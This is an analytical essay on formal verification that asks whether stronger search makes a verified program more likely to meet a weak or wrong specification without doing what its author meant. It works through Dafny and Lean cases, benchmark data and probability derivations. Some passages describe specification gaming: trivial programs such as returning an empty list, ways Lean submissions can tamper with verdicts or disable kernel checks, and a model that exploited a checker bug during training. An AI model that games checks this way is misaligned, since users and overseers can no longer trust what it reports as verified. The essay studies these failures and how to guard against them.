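# Why stronger search shifts formally satisfying outputs toward unintended solutions

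## The argument, and what "stronger search" can mean

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise written statement of what it should do, with a computer checking every step of the proof. Unlike a test, which runs the program on a sample of inputs, a proof covers every input that the statement allows. The idea dates from the 1960s. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) recounts how the expert labour required has limited its use to a narrow set of components, such as operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptographic code. Large language models now write both the program and the proof, and software accepts or rejects each attempt with no person involved.

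Many different programs often satisfy the same written specification, and its author may not want all of them. One argument from AI safety holds that programs that satisfy the specification but defeat its purpose are rare, so a weak or ordinary automated search seldom returns one, but a strong search does. Whether this is true depends on what "strong" means.

### Specifications, proofs and checks

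*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) contains 12,504 specifications for testing whether language models can write verified code. It defines a *specification* as a representation, in a formal language, of the intent behind a program. A specification gives the function's name, its input and output types, and conditions, typically a precondition that the input must satisfy and a postcondition that the result must satisfy. A *proof* formally demonstrates that a particular piece of code meets the specification. A *formal check* is a program that accepts an output, usually code together with its proof, only if the output meets the specification.

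Much of the experimental work uses Dafny and Lean. Dafny is a programming language with built-in support for specifications and a verifier that tries to prove, largely automatically, that the code meets them. Lean is a theorem prover in which a person or a model constructs the proof and a small core program, the kernel, checks it.

A check is *sound* if it never accepts an output that violates the specification. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, write out what acceptance then establishes. Let P be the precondition and Q the postcondition, so that P(x) is true when x is an admissible input and Q(x, y) is true when y is an acceptable result for x. If the check accepts a program M, then

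Q(x, M(x)) holds for every x for which P(x) holds.

This is a strong guarantee, since it covers inputs that nobody tried. But the formula contains only M and the P and Q that the author wrote down, not the author's intention. If the author wanted something but left it out of Q, the check cannot enforce it.

Silva and colleagues give an example from a public benchmark, a program that computes how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step exceeds a given distance. The postcondition requires only a non-negative answer. Their tool replaced the program's whole body with one instruction that sets the result to 0, and Dafny accepted the replacement. For a ladder whose only rung is at height 463, with a longest allowed step of 1, the original program returns 462 and the replacement returns 0.

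The same gap exists in mathematics. The Lean Language Reference, in *Validating a Lean Proof*, distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* points out that anyone can define a complicated statement and name it `TheRiemannHypothesis`, but a proof of that statement need not be a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. More careful checking does not close this gap. The strictest procedure in The Lean Language Reference builds an untrusted proof in a sandbox, replays it through the kernel and compares the proved statement with a trusted copy, but it still depends on someone having written that copy correctly.

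A different kind of failure occurs when an output passes the software's check without meeting the specification, for instance by using a placeholder for a missing proof. Bursuc and colleagues screened the models' answers for such bypasses. The argument about search concerns outputs that do meet the specification.

### A sorting contract with a missing line

A sorting program takes a list and returns the same elements in ascending order. Suppose someone writes the following contract in Dafny and a model supplies the body between the braces.

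```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The line that begins with `ensures` is the postcondition, which requires every earlier element of the output `b` to be no larger than any later one. It does not mention the input `a`. The specification is missing a second line, `ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)`, which would require `b` to contain exactly the elements of `a`, each the same number of times. Without that line, the body shown above passes because it always returns the empty list, which has no two elements out of order.

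Teachers of verification use this omission as a standard warning. Appel (2013), in *Insertion sort exercise*, tells students at Princeton that order is "only half of the specification" of sorting, and has them prove that a program that fills the array with zeros satisfies that half. Students who want to go further then add the condition about the elements. *Another classic mis-specification*, a University of Washington lecture slide, shows a program that writes 1, 2, 3, ..., n into the array.

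Language models write such programs too. Bursuc and colleagues report a Lean task whose author wanted the input's elements in ascending order and without repeats. The specification merged two requirements into the single condition that a number is in the output exactly when it is in the input *and* occurs once in the output. If the output is empty, both sides of this equivalence are false for every number, so it holds. The model returned the empty list with a proof, which Lean accepted. Any selection of the input's distinct elements, in ascending order, also meets the specification. An input with six distinct numbers therefore has 64 permitted outputs, only one of which the author wanted.

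### The quantities in the argument

Let p(o) be the probability that a model proposes the output o in a single attempt, before any selection among attempts and before any further training. The probabilities p form the *base distribution*. For the sorting contract, take these illustrative figures:

| Program that the model writes | Probability | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| A true sort | 0.30 | accepted |
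| Ordered output, wrong elements | 0.0003 | accepted |
| Anything else | 0.6997 | rejected |

The *passing set*, V, contains every output that the check accepts. An *intended output* is a member of V that also does what the author of the specification wanted. An *unintended output* is a member of V that does not, and U is the set of these. Adding up probabilities gives p(V) = 0.3003 and p(U) = 0.0003. The *unintended share* is the probability that an accepted output is unintended:

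p(U) / p(V) = 0.0003 / 0.3003 ≈ 0.001,

or about 0.1%, one accepted program in 1,001.

"Rare" here refers to probability, not number. For any given input, only one list is correctly sorted but infinitely many are in ascending order, so by count nearly every output the contract permits is wrong. Unintended programs are rare only because the model seldom writes them, presumably because functions named `Sort` in the code it learned from were meant to sort. The rarity therefore depends on the generator as much as on the contract, and a different generator given the same contract might write unintended programs more often.

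Search can shift the share only if it also lies somewhere between 0 and 1. Silva and colleagues call a specification *strong* if it permits exactly one result for every admissible input, and *weak* if it permits more than one for some input. Under a strong specification, all passing programs return the same results, so judged by those results either all of them are intended or none is, and search cannot change the share. The argument therefore applies only to weak specifications. Some weak specifications are harmless. For example, a contract for finding a number in a list may leave open which of several positions to return, and the author may be content with any of them. The problem arises when a weak specification permits both results the author would accept and results the author would reject. Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) note in *Spec-Harness* that the extreme case, the postcondition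 `ensures true`, satisfies any verifier and describes nothing about the code.

### The premises

With these definitions the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The passing set V contains unintended outputs.
2. Unintended outputs are rare under the base distribution: p(U)/p(V) is small.
3. A weak search returns typical members of V, in roughly the proportions in which the base distribution supplies them.
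4. A strong search does not return typical members of V.
5. Therefore a strong search returns unintended outputs, or at least returns them more often than a weak search does.

Premises 2 and 3 together imply that a weak search for a sorting program, when it succeeds, returns a true sort about 999 times in 1,000. (One proposed remedy, the quantilizer, also relies heavily on premise 2. It samples from the best-scoring fraction of the base distribution instead of taking the single best candidate.) The step from premise 4 to the conclusion is less secure, because an untypical program can still be one we want. For example, the fastest correct sort that a model could write is also untypical.

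A little arithmetic shows what is missing. Write I for the set of intended outputs and q(o) for the probability that a search, once it has finished, returns the output o. Then

q(U)/q(I) = p(U)/p(I) × [q(U)/p(U)] / [q(I)/p(I)].

The first factor on the right is the odds of an unintended output under the base distribution, which are 1 to 1,000 in the sorting example. The rest of the right-hand side is the multiple by which the search raises the probability of unintended outputs, divided by the same multiple for intended outputs. If a search doubles both probabilities, the odds remain 1 to 1,000. To make a wrong program as likely as a true sort, the search has to multiply the probability of wrong programs by a thousand times as much as it multiplies the probability of true sorts. So premise 4 must also say that strong search raises the probability of unintended outputs by a larger multiple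 than that of intended ones, and by a much larger multiple if unintended outputs are rare under the base distribution. Premises 1 to 3 don't imply this, so it has to come from the way a particular search works.

On this reading, the conclusion is about the proportion of accepted programs that are unintended. If that share stays at 0.1%, a firm that collects ten times as many accepted programs will also collect ten times as many unintended ones. That may be reason enough for concern, but the argument predicts that the share itself will rise.

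### Five ways to strengthen a search

Engineers can make a search stronger in at least five ways. These methods act on different parts of the process, and the argument can be true of some but not others.

The simplest way to strengthen search is to draw more samples. The generator and the check stay the same, but the *search budget*, n, increases. The procedure generates up to n candidates and returns the first that passes. Tan reports that Goedel-Prover, a system that proves theorems in Lean, tried up to 25,600 candidates for its hardest problems. Other procedures add feedback between attempts. Bursuc and colleagues gave each model five attempts on most tasks and passed the checker's error messages back to the model after each failure, so the later attempts were not fresh draws from the same distribution.

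A search can also continue after its first success, collect every candidate that passes, and return the one with the best *second score*, a graded measure such as running time or program length. The base distribution and the check are again unchanged, but the second score now determines which of the accepted outputs is returned. The two kinds of strength interact because the second score has no effect when only one candidate passes, and can affect the result more as the number of passing candidates grows.

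Training against the check changes the generator. The model proposes programs, the check scores them, and an update raises the probability of programs like those that scored well. Tan trained a seven-billion-parameter model this way on Dafny programming tasks. The model wrote eight programs at a time for each task. A program earned a reward of 1 if it verified and 0.1 if it only compiled. Training replaces p with a new distribution, so a single draw (n = 1) can be the product of a very strong search.

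"Stronger" may also mean more capable or more deliberate, and a searcher can be one without the other. A better programmer is more likely to produce a true sort, while a searcher that studies the contract for what it fails to exclude may produce a wrong program on purpose. Appel's students search deliberately in this sense, because the exercise instructs them to find a program that passes and does not sort. The tool that Silva and colleagues built does something similar without understanding the task. It makes small changes to a program, keeps the variants that still verify, and runs them to find one whose results differ from the original's. Skill and the aim of finding a gap affect the odds of U against I separately, so evidence about the effect of one is not evidence about the effect of the other.

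Finally, a search can cover a larger space of candidates. If a generator can write only programs that rearrange a list by swapping pairs of elements, those programs can't add or remove elements. Any of them that puts its output in order is therefore a true sort, even though the contract doesn't require the output to keep the input's elements. If the generator can also assign arbitrary values, it can write a program that fills the list with zeros, even though the contract, check and search budget are unchanged. The unintended share of outputs, which was zero, may then be positive.

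Working systems usually combine several of these forms of stronger search. According to Tan, Goedel-Prover was trained with feedback from Lean's checker and then generated thousands of candidate proofs for hard problems. If such a system returns an unintended output, we can't tell from the output alone whether the training, the size of the search budget or the model's skill was responsible.

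## How unintended outputs pass a formal check, and how rare they are

An unintended output can pass a formal check because the specification is too weak, the specification is wrong, or the checking software has a bug. Only a weak specification accepts a mix of intended and unintended outputs that stronger search can shift. If the specification is wrong, every accepted output is unintended, so stronger search can only increase the chance of finding one. Engineers can fix a bug in the checker without changing the specification.

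### Specifications that are too weak

Let A(x) be the set of results that the postcondition permits for the input x. A specification is strong if A(x) contains exactly one result for every admissible x, and weak if it contains more than one for some admissible x. Silva and colleagues add two cases. A specification is *infeasible* if A(x) is empty for some admissible x, so that no program can meet it, and *vacuous* if no input is admissible, so that every program meets it.

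For the sorting contract, A([3, 1, 2]) contains [1, 2, 3], but also the empty list, [0, 0, 0] and infinitely many other ordered lists. Adding the missing line about the elements would reduce the set to [1, 2, 3] and make the contract strong.

To prove that a specification is strong, Silva and colleagues generate a small program that calls the method twice on the same input, and ask Dafny to prove that the two results are equal. Dafny reasons about a call using only the method's contract, not its body, so the proof succeeds only if the contract determines the result. To prove that a specification is weak, they produce a second verified program that gives different results, as in the ladder example.

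Weak specifications also occur in large verified systems. IronFleet, a distributed system written and verified in Dafny, keeps copies of a service on several computers. Its code discarded repeated requests so that each took effect only once, but the specification did not require this. Silva and colleagues recount how Fonseca and colleagues disabled the safeguard with a small patch, and the system still verified. It could then carry out the same request twice if a client resent it.

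Silva and colleagues examined 3,910 Dafny methods from two benchmarks and found 3,323 weak specifications, or 85%. That figure is inflated because the creators of the larger benchmark had asked a language model for one strong and one weak specification per problem. A more telling figure comes from the files in that benchmark that contain a single method, where 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong were in fact weak. In the smaller benchmark, 51 of 218 specifications were weak, including 19 that its human annotators had labelled strong.

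These counts alone do not show how often V contains unintended outputs, because some weak specifications are harmless. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) compared specifications with the intended behavior. They gave language models 581 programming contest problems and asked for formal specifications in Verus, a verifier for the language Rust. They then ran each specification on correct and incorrect answers, including "hacks", inputs that contestants had devised to break one another's programs. The best of the six models wrote a specification that passed every test on 77.8% of the problems, and the other leading models did so on between 51.1% and 57.8%. Some of the failing specifications rejected correct answers, but accepting incorrect outputs was a recurring fault, which supports the premise that V often contains unintended outputs. A language model acting as a judge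 missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught.

### Specifications that state the wrong thing

A strong specification can be entirely wrong. For example, a contract that requires the input's elements in descending order permits exactly one result for each list, but if the author wanted ascending order, almost all of those results are wrong. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates establish how many results a specification permits, but not whether those results are right.

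Formal mathematics has the clearest cases, because the statement of a theorem is fixed before anyone searches for a proof. Every proof of a given Lean statement establishes the same claim, so choosing the shortest of a thousand accepted proofs can't change what has been proved. The share of accepted proofs that are unintended in this respect is 0 if the statement is faithful to the intended theorem and 1 if it isn't. More search raises the chance of finding a proof but doesn't change this share.

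It can be hard to tell which of these applies, as with Erdős problem 124, one of hundreds of open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In November 2025, Boris Alexeev, a mathematician at the company Harmonic, gave a Lean statement of the problem to Aristotle, Harmonic's theorem-proving system. Aristotle found a proof that Lean accepted.

The problem concerns sets of different number bases d, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. Bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large integer is a sum of one number per base, where each number's digits in its base are all 0 or 1. For example, 14 = 13 + 1 + 0, because 13 is 111 in base 3. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* gives both this version and a harder one from a 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li. The harder version also requires the bases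 to have no common factor and the last k digits of each number to be 0, where k is at least 1. The digit requirement rules out 13 in base 3 and 1 in every base.

Aristotle proved the easier version. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a thread on the Lean community's forum, Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, said that it was a correct proof of a problem Erdős had posed in two collections in 1997, but that the problem was about as hard as one from a mathematical competition. The proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder version. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder version and miswritten it. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, without which the problem followed from a known result. If Erdős did mean the harder version,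 no proof of this Lean statement could have been what he wanted, however capable the system that found it.

The Lean statement also contained an extra hypothesis by mistake, according to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes the collection of Lean problems that Alexeev drew on. Aristotle's proof did not use that hypothesis, so the same argument works without it. One accepted proof can therefore be more useful than another, but the version without the hypothesis is a different theorem and needs its own Lean statement.

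Sometimes a problem's wording allows several readings, and the person who formalises it has to pick one. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes problem 741, one part of which asks about the "density" of a set, a term with several mathematical definitions. An AI system disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another, and the claim is still open under a third.

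*Formal Conjectures* also gives some idea of how often statements are wrong. Its maintainers have corrected 291 unfaithful statements in a collection that now holds 7,559. In nearly half of these cases, the formal statement misrepresented the original text, for instance by omitting a hypothesis. Another third came from overlooking how Lean treats types and operators. One definition was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, but it also required the coefficients above the polynomial's degree to be odd. Those are always 0, so no polynomial could satisfy it. An audit of 100 statements found at least 14 that were unfaithful. Only 3 of those were weaker than intended, while 4 were unprovable and 7 were still valid problems at least as hard as the originals.

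Even if only three in a hundred statements are wrong, they can account for most of a prover's results, because a prover does not settle all statements at the same rate. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 open problems have a misstatement that makes them easy, and that a prover settles 27 of those and 10 of the 970 faithful ones. Then 27 of its 37 results, or 73%, concern the wrong statement. If a better prover settles all 30 easy problems and 300 of the others, the unintended share is 9%. So stronger search can lower the share over a collection of problems, even though it can't change the share for any single statement.

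The figures are invented, but the pattern resembles what researchers report. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) ran a language model with access to Lean on 236 statements of open problems and accepted either a proof or a disproof. The system settled eight of the problems. It also exposed several faulty statements, including a version of the Poincaré conjecture that lacked a hypothesis, by disproving them in a few steps. Similarly, when the maintainers of the collection inspect what automated provers find, most of it turns out to reveal errors in the statements.

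Lean tasks that require an answer as well as a proof are more like programming tasks. *Formal Conjectures* gives the example of completing the equation 1 / 2 * 2 = ?. If the task does not fix the type of number, a solver can write 1 as a rational number and prove the equation. It can also write 0 as a natural number, because Lean's division of natural numbers discards the remainder and makes 1 / 2 equal to 0. The solver's choice changes what the finished theorem means, so the specification allows search to find an unintended answer. The maintainers now fix the type in advance.

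### Faults in the checker

Adamczewski and Bloom had to guard against a third kind of failure when they built their benchmark of 68 open Erdős problems. A submission to Lean is code, and some of it runs while Lean compiles it. It could tamper with the recorded verdict, use a debugging option to switch off the kernel's check, or redefine a term in the theorem so that the theorem becomes trivially true. They therefore use Comparator, a tool that follows the sandbox-and-replay procedure described earlier and also compares every definition the theorem depends on with a trusted copy. This still requires the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox to work correctly, and at least one model has learned to exploit a bug in such software during training.

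An independent second checker is a good defence against checker bugs, because a trick that exploits a bug in one program will probably fail in another. It does not protect against a weak or wrong specification.

### Three meanings of "rare"

The argument's second premise is that unintended outputs are rare. This could mean that they make up a small fraction, by count, of the outputs that pass the check, that the generator seldom produces them, or that they are hard to find. One of these can be true while another is false.

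Under the sorting contract, far more possible outputs are unintended than intended, but the unintended ones make up only 0.1% of accepted programs. A generator that writes a wrong program with probability 0.0003 needs about 3,300 attempts, on average, to produce one, while a person looking for a gap in the contract may think of the empty list in seconds.

Count and probability can also differ in the other direction. For example, a generator might build its output in steps and get each step right with probability 0.95. Once in 10,000 attempts, it starts on a shortcut that meets the specification without doing the job and needs only four more steps. Otherwise it attempts the intended solution, which may be long. An output passes only if every step is right.

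| | Honest solution takes 60 steps | Honest solution takes 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a complete honest solution | 0.046 | 0.000035 |
| Probability of a complete shortcut | 0.000081 | 0.000081 |
| Unintended share | 0.18% | 70% |

The generator takes the shortcut equally often in both columns, and only the success rate of its honest attempts differs. Even if unintended outputs were rare by count, with only one shortcut and thousands of ways to write the honest solution, the shortcut would still supply 70% of the accepted outputs in the right-hand column. Formal verification may make this kind of imbalance more likely, because an honest program often needs a long proof and a trivial one needs hardly any. In work by Moalla and colleagues, one accepted proof ran to 7,124 lines, while the disproofs of faulty statements were short.

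Evidence from Dafny suggests that gaps in weak specifications are usually not hard to find. Silva and colleagues built a tool that makes edits as simple as swapping the first two elements of a list. For 91.9% of the weak specifications, it found a program that gave different results but still verified. The search started from a program that already passed, some of the specifications were weak by design, and a different result is not always an unwanted one. Even so, for most weak specifications the search needed no understanding of the task.

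### A larger space of candidates

Researchers in automated program repair encountered this problem before language models could write proofs. A repair system takes a program with a known bug, generates candidate patches and keeps one that makes the program pass its tests. In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2016), Fan Long and Martin Rinard studied sixteen versions of the search spaces of two such systems, SPR and Prophet. For a given bug, a search space typically contained at most one correct patch and orders of magnitude more incorrect patches that passed all the tests.

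They also let the systems choose from larger and richer sets of patches. These sets contained correct patches for more of the bugs, yet the systems sometimes found fewer correct patches. One reason was that the systems needed more time to test the extra candidates. The other was that the larger sets also contained more incorrect patches that passed, and a system could find one of these before the correct patch.

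These ratios do not carry over to test suites, which are almost always much weaker than formal specifications. A program that passes the tests can still do anything on inputs they do not cover.

The effect of a larger space is more general, though. Suppose the enlargement adds probability ΔV to the passing set, of which ΔU is unintended, and leaves the probabilities of the old candidates in the same proportions. The unintended share then rises exactly when

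ΔU / ΔV > p(U) / p(V),

that is, when the newly available passing outputs are worse on average than the old ones. This can happen when the swap-only sorting generator gains the ability to assign arbitrary values. If a generator instead gains access to a library that already contains a verified sorting function, true sorts become easier to write and the share will probably fall.

Long and Rinard concluded that a repair system needs information beyond the tests to pick out the correct patches. A language model gets some such information from the code it was trained on, and often from a comment or a description of the task. None of this is part of the formal check, but it affects what the model proposes.

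### When the premise holds

Agarwal and colleagues illustrate weak specifications with a search task. The program has to return the leftmost position of a number in a sorted list, but one faulty specification only requires that the number occur at the returned position. In the list [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], counting from 0, the leftmost 20 is at position 1. An ordinary binary search checks the middle first and returns position 2, which satisfies the faulty specification because there is a 20 there too.

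The unintended program here is the one in the textbook, so a model can produce it without searching for a loophole. A model given only the faulty specification will probably write that program, and most accepted programs will then be unintended. A model also given the sentence that asks for the leftmost position is more likely to write the intended program, and the unintended share of accepted programs may be small. The specification, the check and the set of programs that pass are the same in both cases.

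The model is likely to assign unintended outputs low probability, as the argument requires, when it has good evidence of what the author wants and can easily produce an honest solution. Sorting a list in a function called `Sort` meets both conditions. The premise becomes doubtful when the honest solution is long or beyond the model's ability, or when the most natural program that meets the specification is not the one the author had in mind. In those cases, even a weak search will often return an unintended output if it returns anything, so a stronger search has less room to increase the share of unintended outputs.

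## Drawing more samples until one passes

A larger search budget gives a model more chances to write one of the rare programs that exploit a gap in the specification. But if the search returns the first candidate that passes, these programs make up the same share of the answers it returns for a given task, whatever the budget.

### Why the budget cancels out

Suppose the candidates are independent draws from the base distribution p. For the search to return a particular passing output o on attempt k, the first k − 1 candidates must all fail, which has probability (1 − p(V))^(k−1). Then the k-th candidate must be o, which has probability p(o). Adding this up over n attempts gives

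P(the search returns o) = [p(o) / p(V)] × [1 − (1 − p(V))^n].

The second bracket is the probability that at least one of the n candidates passes, and it is the same for every o. Adding up over the unintended outputs and dividing by the probability that the search returns anything removes the bracket:

unintended share = p(U) / p(V), for every n.

In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) proves the equivalent formula for correct outputs when a search generates all n candidates and then picks one of the accepted ones at random. That search has the same output distribution as one that stops at the first success.

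A search for a sorting program succeeds 30% of the time with one attempt and 97% of the time with ten. In both cases, one accepted program in 1,001 is wrong. When the search succeeds, every passing program is 1/0.3003, or about 3.3, times as likely to be returned as it was to be drawn in a single sample, so there is still one wrong program for every 1,000 correct ones. The argument's fourth premise, that a strong search does not return typical members of V, is therefore false for this kind of search.

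A search can find an unintended output without returning it. Among 10,000 draws for the sorting contract, the probability of at least one unintended program is 1 − 0.9997^10,000, or 95%. But those draws also contain about 3,000 true sorts, and only about three unintended programs. A search that stops at the first success usually stops within a few draws. A search that makes all 10,000 draws and picks an accepted program at random still has only a 0.1% chance of picking an unintended one. That chance is higher only if the selection favors unintended programs, as a second score might.

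For the same reason, a larger budget cannot lower the share of accepted outputs that are unintended. In the earlier example, where the honest solution takes 200 steps, that share was 70%. A budget a thousand times larger would make it more likely that some sample passes, but the share would still be 70%.

The derivation assumes that every attempt comes from the same distribution and that the search treats all passing outputs alike. Working systems often violate one or both assumptions. For example, the distribution changes between attempts if the system uses feedback from the checker, or if it switches from a cheap model to an expensive one after ten failures. The unintended share may then change too.

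A less obvious exception arises when a system runs its attempts in parallel and returns whichever passes the check first. Finishing time then acts as an unintended second score, which favours programs that are quick to write and verify, such as the one that returns an empty list.

### How far the check moves the distribution

What the search returns is the base distribution conditioned on V. Each passing output has probability p(o)/p(V), and every other output has probability 0. The KL divergence of a distribution q from p, a measure of how far q has moved from p, is the average of log2(q(o)/p(o)) over outputs drawn from q. Here the ratio q(o)/p(o) equals 1/p(V) for every output that the search can return, so

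KL divergence = log2(1/p(V)) = log2(1/0.3003) ≈ 1.7 bits.

Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, study this distribution as the ideal for a system whose outputs must always satisfy a constraint. Of all the distributions that contain only passing outputs, it is the closest to the base distribution. The reason is that for any distribution r of this kind,

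KL(r, p) = KL(r, p conditioned on V) + log2(1/p(V)).

The last term is the same for every r, and the term before it is zero only if r is p conditioned on V. So for the sorting contract, any method that guarantees every output passes must move the distribution by at least 1.7 bits. Any movement beyond that changes the proportions among the passing programs.

Only that additional movement can change the unintended share. For example, a search that returned only wrong sorting programs, in their base proportions, would be log2(1/0.0003) or 11.7 bits from p. The check accounts for 1.7 of those bits, and the other 10 come from selecting wrong programs over true sorts. By contrast, if only one candidate in a million passes the check for a hard theorem, sampling until one passes moves the distribution by 20 bits without changing the proportions among the passing outputs. A large KL divergence is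 therefore not evidence of a raised unintended share unless one knows how much of it comes from changes within V.

Sampling can take very long if p(V) is small, so engineers often replace p with a distribution p′ that passes more often, for instance by describing the constraint in the prompt. The accepted outputs then follow p′ conditioned on V, and their unintended share is p′(U)/p′(V). Kim and colleagues prove that if p′ is close to the ideal distribution, it has a high acceptance rate and its accepted outputs also stay close to the ideal. But a high acceptance rate does not guarantee that the accepted outputs are close to the ideal. A prompt that asks for code Dafny can verify easily might raise the acceptance rate by making trivial programs more common, which would also raise the unintended share.

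### A second, harder task

Users give a search system many tasks, and the budget affects which of them get an answer. Suppose half of all requests are for the sorting program and half are for a much harder program. On the harder task, a single attempt produces an intended program with probability 0.000001 and an unintended one that passes with probability 0.00001, so p(V) = 0.000011 and 91% of accepted programs are unintended. On each task, the search stops at the first program that passes or after n attempts.

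| Budget n | Sorting requests answered | Hard requests answered | Unintended share of all accepted programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 100% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 10% | 9% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 67% | 36% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 100% | 46% |

In the row for n = 10,000, the search finds a passing program for nearly every sorting request, and for a hard request with probability 1 − (1 − 0.000011)^10,000 = 0.104. For one request of each kind, it returns an average of 1 + 0.104 = 1.104 programs. Of these, 0.001 are unintended sorting programs and 0.104 × 0.91 = 0.095 are unintended programs for the hard task. The unintended share is 0.096/1.104, or 9%.

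The unintended share of all accepted programs rises from 0.1% to 46%, even though in every row it is 0.1% for sorting and 91% for the hard task. The overall share rises because more attempts add answers to the hard task, which make up almost none of the answers with one attempt and half of them with a million.

The same calculation works for any collection of tasks. Write A(t, n) for the probability that the search answers task t within n attempts, and u(t) for the unintended share on that task. If the tasks are equally frequent, the overall share is

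Σ A(t, n) u(t) / Σ A(t, n).

At n = 1, the overall share is an average of the shares u(t), weighted by how likely each task is to yield a passing output. As n grows, the weights become equal and the overall share approaches the plain average of the u(t), here (0.1% + 91%)/2 ≈ 46%. So the overall share is higher with a very large budget than with a single attempt if the tasks that seldom yield a passing output tend to have a high unintended share, and lower if they tend to have a low one. It may fall for the collection of open mathematical problems discussed earlier, because the misstated problems are often the easy ones.

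A system can also move its budget between tasks. Iyengar simulated a policy that stops work on each task at the first accepted candidate and gives the unused attempts to tasks without an answer. On programming contest problems, this raised the proportion of problems with a correct answer by 0.56 percentage points on average. In the two-task example, the policy would also raise the unintended share. If each pair of requests has 20,000 attempts between them, the sorting request uses about three and the hard one gets the rest. The proportion of hard requests answered then rises from 10% to 20%, and the unintended share rises from 9% to 15%.

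In the example, the number of attempts an answer took is also strong evidence about whether it is the intended one. A program accepted on the first attempt has a 0.1% chance of being unintended. That chance rises to 49% on the thirtieth attempt and 91% on the fiftieth, because a sorting request almost never needs that many attempts. Such late answers are rare at modest budgets, but a firm that recorded attempts could pick them out for inspection.

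### Why harder tasks tend to have a higher share

Some tasks are far harder for language models than others. Iyengar reports that the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved competition problems from the MATH benchmark in 27% of attempts on average. Ten attempts at each problem solved 61% of them at least once, compared with the 96% expected if all were equally hard, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Extra attempts on a benchmark like this go mostly to problems the model rarely answers correctly.

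*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives what this does to the unintended share. Let α be the probability that an attempt at a task is correct, and ε the probability that the check accepts an incorrect attempt. If the check accepts every correct attempt, then

unintended share = (1 − α)ε / [α + (1 − α)ε].

The unintended share of accepted outputs falls as α, the fraction of attempts the model gets right, rises, as in the earlier example of honest solutions that take 60 or 200 steps. Suppose the check wrongly accepts 1% of incorrect attempts. If the model gets half of its attempts right, 1% of accepted outputs are unintended. That share rises to 50% if the model gets 1% right, and to 91% if it gets 0.1% right. The budget is not in the formula and matters only because a large budget brings in answers to tasks with a small α. *Mining or Synthesis?* describes this as a bias in the training data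 that developers collect.

The hard task in the table need not have a worse specification than the sorting task. Its check accepts an incorrect program with probability 0.00001, whereas the sorting contract accepts one with probability 0.0003/0.7, or about 0.0004. The hard task's check is about forty times less likely to accept an incorrect program, but 91% of the programs it accepts are incorrect because correct ones are so rare.

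Harder tasks do not necessarily have higher shares, because ε can also vary from task to task. For example, ε is 0 if the specification permits only the intended result.

### Programs checked by unit tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured these effects in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, using ordinary tests instead of a formal check. The models they used are now old, including GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 family, but the results are directly relevant to the derivation above.

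The experiment used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python programming tasks in which each task comes with a few tests. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add many more tests. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the check and the extended tests as a stand-in for what the author wanted. A *false positive* is a program that passes the original tests but fails the extended ones, so it corresponds to an unintended output. For each model, they collected at least 200 samples per task on HumanEval+ and at least 50 on MBPP+. They collected 1,000 per task on HumanEval+ for the weak model Command Light, which often produced no passing program. After they removed tasks with inconsistent or faulty tests, 150 tasks remained in HumanEval+ and 321 in MBPP+.

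In one false positive, the model Code Llama 7B had to sort a string of number words, such as "three one one", and wrote a program that dropped repeated words. As with the sorting contract that was missing a line, the output was in order but was not a rearrangement of the input. The original tests did not catch this.

For each model, Stroebl and colleagues estimated the probability that a program is right given that it passes the original tests. Averaged over tasks, this is the accuracy the model would reach with unlimited samples. This accuracy rose roughly linearly with the model's single-attempt accuracy, so a larger share of the weaker models' passing programs were false positives. For several models, it was below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy. No number of samples could bring those models up to GPT-4o's level, because more samples do not change the proportion of passing programs that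 are right.

Much of this effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval+ tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP+ tasks, less than 90% of the passing programs were correct. The relationship with model strength was more pronounced on those tasks. This fits the formula from *Mining or Synthesis?*, in which a model's accuracy matters only if the check accepts some wrong programs.

Iyengar reports that stronger models had a *higher* false-positive rate on HumanEval, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This seems to contradict the previous finding, but the false-positive rate is the proportion of wrong programs that pass, while the unintended share is the proportion of passing programs that are wrong. On these benchmarks, the unintended share was lower for stronger models. A strong model's wrong programs are often nearly right, so a higher proportion of them pass the tests, but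 it writes fewer wrong programs. For example, if a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, about 3% of its passing programs are wrong. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, about 12% of its passing programs are wrong.

### More attempts, more false positives

Stroebl and colleagues also found that the more attempts it took to get an accepted program, the more likely that program was to be a false positive. They note that this is surprising at first, since each attempt is independent of the earlier ones. They attribute it to a split between easy and hard tasks. Easy tasks yield an accepted program within a few attempts, which leaves the hard tasks, where false positives are more common.

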